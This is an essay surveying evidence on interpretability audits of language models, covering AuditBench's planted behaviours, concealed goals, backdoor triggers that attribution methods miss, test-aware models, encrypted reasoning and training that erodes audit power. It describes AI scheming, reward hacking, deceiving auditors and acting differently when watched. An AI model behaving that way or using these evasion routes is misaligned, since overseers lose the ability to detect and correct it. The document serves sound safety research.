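A more direct test of reading internals is to hide a problem in a model and see whether auditors find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the goal without being told about it. Interpretability tools also revealed features related to the goal. The three teams' success shows that auditors can find a concealed goal, but not how much reading internals helped them.

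Other evidence from 2025 is mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors without access to internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. But Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations with test models and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

AuditBench allows a fairer comparison because the same auditor works with different tools. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess describes the planted behaviour.

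| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and forcing the first words of an answer | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools in the middle three rows need no access to the model's internals. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts and collects the answers. Without the helper model, the three tools were no better than chat.

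The results for tools that use internals depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On the easiest group, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the strongest training against confessing, the same tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though on one model that was biased against AI regulation they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 of 16 runs. On that model, two tools that used a helper model and no internal access succeeded in 15.

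Sometimes the agent failed to use the available evidence. For example, one model wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Wu and Che's better results may partly reflect an easier task, since they compared conversations that showed the objective with ones that didn't, which an auditor can do only by already knowing which behaviour to look for.

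None of the tools in AuditBench locates a circuit and explains it step by step, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about the partial audit. It does show that access to internals is not enough to make an auditor more successful. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reported a similar result for behaviour that nobody had planted. Agents had to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer, and those with tools for reading the model's activity did no better than those that read only the conversation.

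The way researchers plant a problem also affects how easily an auditor can find it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gave an auditing agent medical models with planted biases. Without using internals, the agent found a bias more often when the model's outputs stated it more often (rank correlation 0.79). Tools that read internals also revealed more about models that scored better on the paper's checks of how well the bias had been planted. Success on planted problems may therefore be weak evidence that an auditor can find a problem that arose during ordinary training, especially if the model's outputs never state it.

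## What the unexamined remainder can hide

An auditor who has read the relevant part and found nothing wrong still has to show that nothing in the remainder could overturn that conclusion. In the 2023 dialogue, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that anyone could do this for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Any unexplained component could contain the scheming. The chance of missing it depends on how the auditor chose which components to read and how many of the components involved in scheming would look suspicious.

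Greenblatt also expected the relevant part to be hard to read without the components that feed it. An exchange with Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, shows why. Suppose a model has one feature for "this statement is true" and another for "people believe this statement". If the two agree on every example that people can label, labelled data can't distinguish them. Marks proposed looking at what feeds each feature, since only the second should depend on features for social reasoning. Greenblatt replied that a search might return 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with many weak connections that only add to the confusion.

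Gaps in understanding also compound along a chain of connections. In the pruned graph for completing an acronym, the remaining nodes accounted for 70% of the inputs to important nodes. If an auditor could explain 70% of the inputs at each of three steps, the whole trace would account for only about a third of the influence.

Harmless components may combine to cause harm. Greenblatt thought that even an explanation of the entire model, written as a huge program with understandable variables, might not rule out scheming that arises from unforeseen interactions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a research plan that addresses this problem. A single neuron can't be deceptive, so an auditor who checked neurons one at a time would approve every model. To be safe, a model needs pieces that are individually harmless and unable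 to coordinate. One way to ensure this is to divide the model into simple, statistically independent pieces.

For example, a model might cause harm only when two components are active at once, each of which is active on 1 prompt in 10,000. Harm then occurs on 1 prompt in 100 million if the components activate independently, but on 1 in 10,000 if the same cue activates both. An auditor who measured each component separately would get the same figures in both cases. Such measurements also miss smaller interactions, such as cancellation and self-repair.

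### How much performance an explanation must cover

Greenblatt's demand that an explanation account for 98% or 99% of a model's performance rests on how little separates one generation of models from the next. Suppose that simple word-frequency statistics predict text with a loss of 7.0, a weaker model has a loss of 1.8 and a stronger model has a loss of 1.7. On a scale from the statistics to the stronger model, the weaker model scores

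(7.0 − 1.8) / (7.0 − 1.7) = 98%.

An explanation of the stronger model that also scores 98% predicts text no better than the weaker model does, so it might leave out everything that only the stronger model can do. Buck Shlegeris made a similar point in the dialogue, noting that GPT-2 small is already most of the way up a scale from an ablated model to GPT-4.

In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the components rated above 0.5 performed only as well as the whole model had 8% of the way through training. Yet if word-frequency statistics gave a loss of 7 on the same text, those components would score 93% against that baseline.

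The same score may also hide more in a more capable model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of short posts, suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its output considerably, while GPT-4 might still get many common predictions roughly right with only 5% of its circuits. If this conjecture is correct, an auditor would need a stricter threshold for each new generation of models.

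At the time of the dialogue, explanations of individual components fell far short of 98%. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of repeating a word from earlier in the text. That description accounted for 77% of the head's effect on the loss, and a more specific description accounted for 30% to 40%.

Nanda called the 98% argument compelling but doubted that useful work required such a high score. Nanda expected the safety-relevant differences to lie in a few places, and thought some of the missing performance might be a side effect of ablation, which puts a model in states it doesn't normally enter. Shlegeris asked why anyone should blame the ablation when the explanation might be wrong. The score alone can't show whether the ablation or the explanation is at fault. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if a different algorithm were hiding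 in an unexplained half of the performance.

Greenblatt was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation before scoring it. That could remove errors caused by ablation, but it might also teach the model to do what the explanation had left out.

Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the ACDC search algorithm, replied that an explanation's performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge it on a narrow task. His argument suits a partial audit better. Greenblatt agreed that judging explanations on a narrow task could work where a stronger model far outperforms a weaker one. If GPT-3.5 does half as well as GPT-4 on a task, an explanation that recovers 80% of GPT-4's performance must include something that GPT-3.5 lacks.

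In Greenblatt's illustrative figures, GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of interview-level programming problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, so an explanation that solved 40% would be impressive. Greenblatt expected this to be much harder than recovering 80% of text prediction, because a task score is more sensitive to small errors. An auditor studying social reasoning should therefore choose tasks that weaker models fail. If much smaller models can also answer a false-belief story, explaining how a larger model answers it would reveal little about what makes the larger model more dangerous.

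### Incomplete coverage as evidence

Shlegeris didn't think explanations become useful at a single threshold. The better measure is a likelihood ratio, which compares how often safe and unsafe models would pass the same audit. Greenblatt doubted that interpretability would ever justify a ratio above 10 against scheming, even if the field did well.

A simple model shows what a ratio of 10 requires. Let r be the probability that an audit would expose scheming in a model that is scheming. For a partial audit, this means that enough of the mechanism lies in the relevant part and that the auditor recognises it. If safe models always pass, the ratio is

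1 / (1 − r).

The table starts from a 20% chance that the model is scheming.

| r | Likelihood ratio | Chance of scheming after the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.25% |

The size of the relevant part doesn't appear in the formula. An auditor who read 0.1% of the weights could still claim an r of 0.9, given good enough reasons to expect any scheming to pass through those weights. This is the best case for a partial audit. But the auditor has to estimate r, and the main reason for a high estimate is the argument from a necessary capability, which depends on doubtful assumptions.

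Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the dialogue, suggested examining randomly chosen circuits instead. If scheming alters at least 1% of a model's circuits, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including an altered one. If it alters only 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The auditor would also have to recognise an altered circuit, perhaps because its behaviour depends on a signal that switches the model between honesty and deceit.

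Random sampling gives each part of the remainder a known chance of being examined, but the remainder may be harder to interpret than the relevant part. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao wrote that even in weight-sparse models, randomly selected neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits his team isolated.

Researchers could try to measure r by planting schemes in test models and counting how many an audit finds. Shlegeris pointed out that if the planters can use only simple training methods, their schemes may be easier to find than natural ones. If they can use any method, they can design schemes to defeat the auditor's tools, even when those tools would have caught natural ones. The success rate on planted schemes could therefore overestimate or underestimate r.

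### Screening off the remainder

A partial audit assumes that an auditor can answer one question without understanding the whole model. The first commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objects that a perfect answer would still require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. A weaker aim is to answer more reliably than other methods can. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this aim, but now thinks that self-repair and attention heads that oppose the right answer make it hard in practice.

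In a comment on the dialogue, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a possible way to rule out hidden influences without reading all of them. The method is to look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines an outcome. These variables screen off the rest of the network, meaning that once their values are known, the rest gives no further information about the outcome.

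In the small network used to compare search methods, the output is M = 3D + C, and D can't exceed 2. The nodes A and B affect M only through D, so C and D screen them off. If C can't exceed 1, M can't exceed 7, whatever the values of A and B and however many other nodes feed D. An auditor could establish that limit without reading any of those nodes, but it would be wrong if the auditor had missed a direct connection from B to M.

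To define the requirement in general, let S be the screening variables, R everything else in the network, and Y the property of the output that the auditor cares about. Screening requires a function g such that

Y = g(S)

whatever values the network gives R. To test this, the auditor could hold S at its values from one prompt, give R values from many other prompts, including adversarially chosen combinations, and check that Y doesn't change. Success on a sample would still leave open whether the equation holds on other inputs.

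Even perfect screening may not be enough for a safety claim. A refusal switch screens off everything earlier in the network, but a disguised request can still set the switch wrongly. The auditor has to show either that every possible value of S leads to acceptable behaviour or that the network can't produce the dangerous values. Showing the second requires understanding the components that set S.

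Wentworth thought 99% was a reasonable everyday standard for screening, but that some outcomes would require much greater precision. If S determines each token correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it determines a whole 100-token answer correctly only 37% of the time. At 99.99% per token, the figure is 99%.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that interpretability researchers already look for small sets of this kind. But a circuit has to include a large fraction of the model to reach 99%. Wentworth blamed primitive methods and recommended studying whatever remained unexplained until the total reached 99%. Shah thought the networks were probably messy, in which case better methods wouldn't solve the problem. But he wasn't convinced that interpretability needed to reach 99% to be useful.

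Sparse autoencoders don't settle the disagreement. Bushnaq objected that they describe a model's activity with more variables than it originally had, whereas a summary should use fewer. Nanda replied that only a few features matter on any one input. That helps explain a single answer, but an auditor making a claim about all inputs would have to consider every feature that could become active.

The certificates of He and colleagues come closer to a test of screening, since the answer usually followed the patched heads instead of the rest of the network. But they allow exceptions and cover only narrow tasks, so they don't show that the remainder has no influence.

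### Mechanisms that no prompt triggers

Some mechanisms may stay inactive on every prompt in the search. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If a component that responds to the trigger has an activity of 0 on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, attribution patching gives it a score of

(0 − 0) × gradient = 0,

however strongly it could affect the output. Activation patching also gives 0, because it replaces the component's activity with the same value. The component ends up in the remainder, and the relevant part passes its ablation tests.

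*SafeSeek* found compact circuits for planted triggers, but its researchers knew the triggers and could include them in the search. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger would have to examine the connections that feed into the safety-relevant part, including those that no test prompt uses. Even the main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 32 connections that the circuit doesn't use.

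Greenblatt suggested a harmless way to test whether this kind of reading works. Researchers would train a model to adopt a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code, then ask an auditor to work out the condition from the model's internals. Nanda thought an auditor with good sparse autoencoders might be able to do this by looking for surprising connections to a sadness feature. The auditor would search for the cause of a known behaviour, and so wouldn't need to start with a prompt that contains the trigger.

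Dearnaley distinguished two ways that scheming might arise. A model has to learn how human schemers behave to predict stories about them, and it might later use the same mechanism to scheme itself. An auditor could activate that mechanism by running the model on such stories, then trace it. But if training had created a separate copy of the mechanism, or repurposed a spare one, the stories might not activate it. Dearnaley thought that a mechanism would probably decay if training never used it. As a safeguard, developers could save many versions of the model during training and look for a copy that changes its role, though this would take a lot of work.

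Nanda told 80,000 Hours that models are already good at telling when someone is testing them and sometimes act differently as a result. If every prompt in a search looks like a test, a component that recognises tests may be equally active on both prompts in each pair. Comparing the two would then miss it, even though it might determine how the model behaves in real use. An auditor could look for it by comparing artificial prompts with realistic ones. Nanda suggested that interpretability might show when a model is thinking about being tested, or even prevent it from doing so.

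ARC hopes to estimate the rate of dangerous behaviour without seeing an example of it. Its researchers want to calculate the rate from the weights and a description of the likely inputs, and never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. The post illustrates this principle with the problem of estimating an average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where each number has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

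Suppose 1,000 of these numbers have been checked and add up to 40. Sampling assumes that the rest are similar and estimates an average of 0.04. ARC's method starts from a reason to expect an average near 0 and treats the values as unrelated. The checked numbers then give no information about the rest, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The post acknowledges that such an estimate could be terrible if the reason for expecting an average near 0 is unsound.

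For simple networks, averaged over random choices of their weights, ARC has an algorithm that is more efficient than sampling. Trained models are harder because training adds structure that the estimator has to take into account, and ARC acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The approach addresses what a prompt-based search misses, but auditors can't yet apply it to a language model.

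Auditors may also be limited in what they can learn from finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that, in practice, its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, reading them would not help an auditor. ARC therefore plans to observe a model's structure as it forms during training. That would require access to the training process, which an outside auditor may not have.

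### Reasoning over many steps

A circuit usually describes one pass through a network, which produces one token. That token then becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that reasons in writing may run thousands of passes, so its conclusion can depend on a long sequence of them connected by text.

Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that a customer trusts her sister, and 2,000 tokens later writes a message that mentions the sister to influence the customer. A search for the components responsible for that message, run at the later point, will find those that read and reuse the earlier sentence. It may leave out the components that inferred whom the customer trusts, because they did that work in an earlier forward pass, so no subgraph from a single pass contains the whole mechanism.

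A model uses the same weights on every pass, so an auditor who understood the relevant part on all inputs would not need a new explanation for each step. However, the evidence for existing circuits covers particular prompts, and the text a model writes for itself is a different kind of input. If each attribution graph takes one to two hours, tracing every token of a 5,000-token answer by hand would take roughly 2.5 to 5 researcher-years.

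Reading the text takes much less effort than analyzing circuits. Greenblatt noted in 2023 that people could already use a model's written reasoning to rule out problematic thinking to a considerable degree without understanding its internals. An auditor could therefore use the text to follow the links between passes and save circuit analysis for the important steps. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Greenblatt also described cases where a model can answer without written reasoning and then gives an unrelated justification. A model might also encrypt its thoughts, according to another reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

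In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with long written reasoning, complex environments and models that act as agents. An agent makes the problem harder because its next input may contain search results, messages from other people or program output, so the mechanism behind a harmful action could run partly outside the model.

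### How long an audit remains valid

An audit applies to one set of weights, and further training changes them. He and colleagues, studying Pythia, and Yu and colleagues, studying refusal, found that the components behind a behaviour can shift during training. In Pythia, they shifted while accuracy stayed high. Neither team was checking a completed safety audit, so their results don't show how often an audit's conclusion would become false.

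Repeating the tests may take much less work than repeating the search. In He and colleagues' experiments, all the certificates together took about 4% as many interventions as the searches and preliminary tests, so a developer could check an old part after every update. But a successful check would show only that the old part still does its job. Training could have added a new mechanism to the remainder without changing the part, so the developer would also need to search again.

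*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* recommends ongoing auditing while developers build more capable systems, to catch problems early. Nanda hoped that confidence in one generation of models might help developers trust the next, but told 80,000 Hours that this was unclear. Auditors doing a partial audit can use the previous model for ideas about where to look, but they can't conclude from it that the same components matter in a model with different weights.

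### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Finding a fault requires much less coverage than ruling one out. Greenblatt thought that interpretability could provide strong evidence of deception by helping researchers find inputs that make a model try to take over. Researchers can then run the model on such an input and observe what it does. The behaviour itself is the evidence, so it matters little whether their explanation covers 99% of the model or 1%. Gao and colleagues used this approach on a harmless problem, where reading the bracket-counting circuit led them to long lists that cause the full model to make mistakes.

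Tools for reading a model's internals may also shorten the search for a fault. Nanda said on 80,000 Hours that when teams at Anthropic looked for a model's concealed goal in an experiment, a team that could use a sparse autoencoder won, and its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. One fast team is weak evidence about the size of the advantage. Shlegeris expected that simpler methods, such as asking a model questions, would often find evidence of scheming more easily.

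Nanda's team investigated a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and concluded that it was confused instead. A partial explanation was useful here because the researchers were looking for the cause of a behaviour they had already seen. They didn't need to show that the model had no other faults.

By 2025, Nanda no longer expected interpretability to support claims that a model is free of deception. Making such a claim would require believing that "there's not enough things I don't understand left to contain the deception". Nanda compared the claim to guaranteeing that a person will never betray you, and didn't think any other method could provide that guarantee either. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda therefore recommended interpretability as one of several safeguards. An audit with an r of 0.5 would be a valuable safeguard because it would catch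 half of all scheming models, but it would provide weak assurance, since passing would only halve the odds that a model was scheming.

The two uses can also conflict. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes auditing as a chance to discard a model with a dangerous flaw and try again, provided that the model isn't trying to deceive the auditor's tools. But if a developer keeps changing the training until a model passes, the process may favour flaws that the audit can't detect. A commenter on Gao's post expected this to happen more slowly if developers use the audit to choose between approaches than if they train directly against it. Either way, r would fall with repeated use, and a clean result would provide less assurance than it did the first time.
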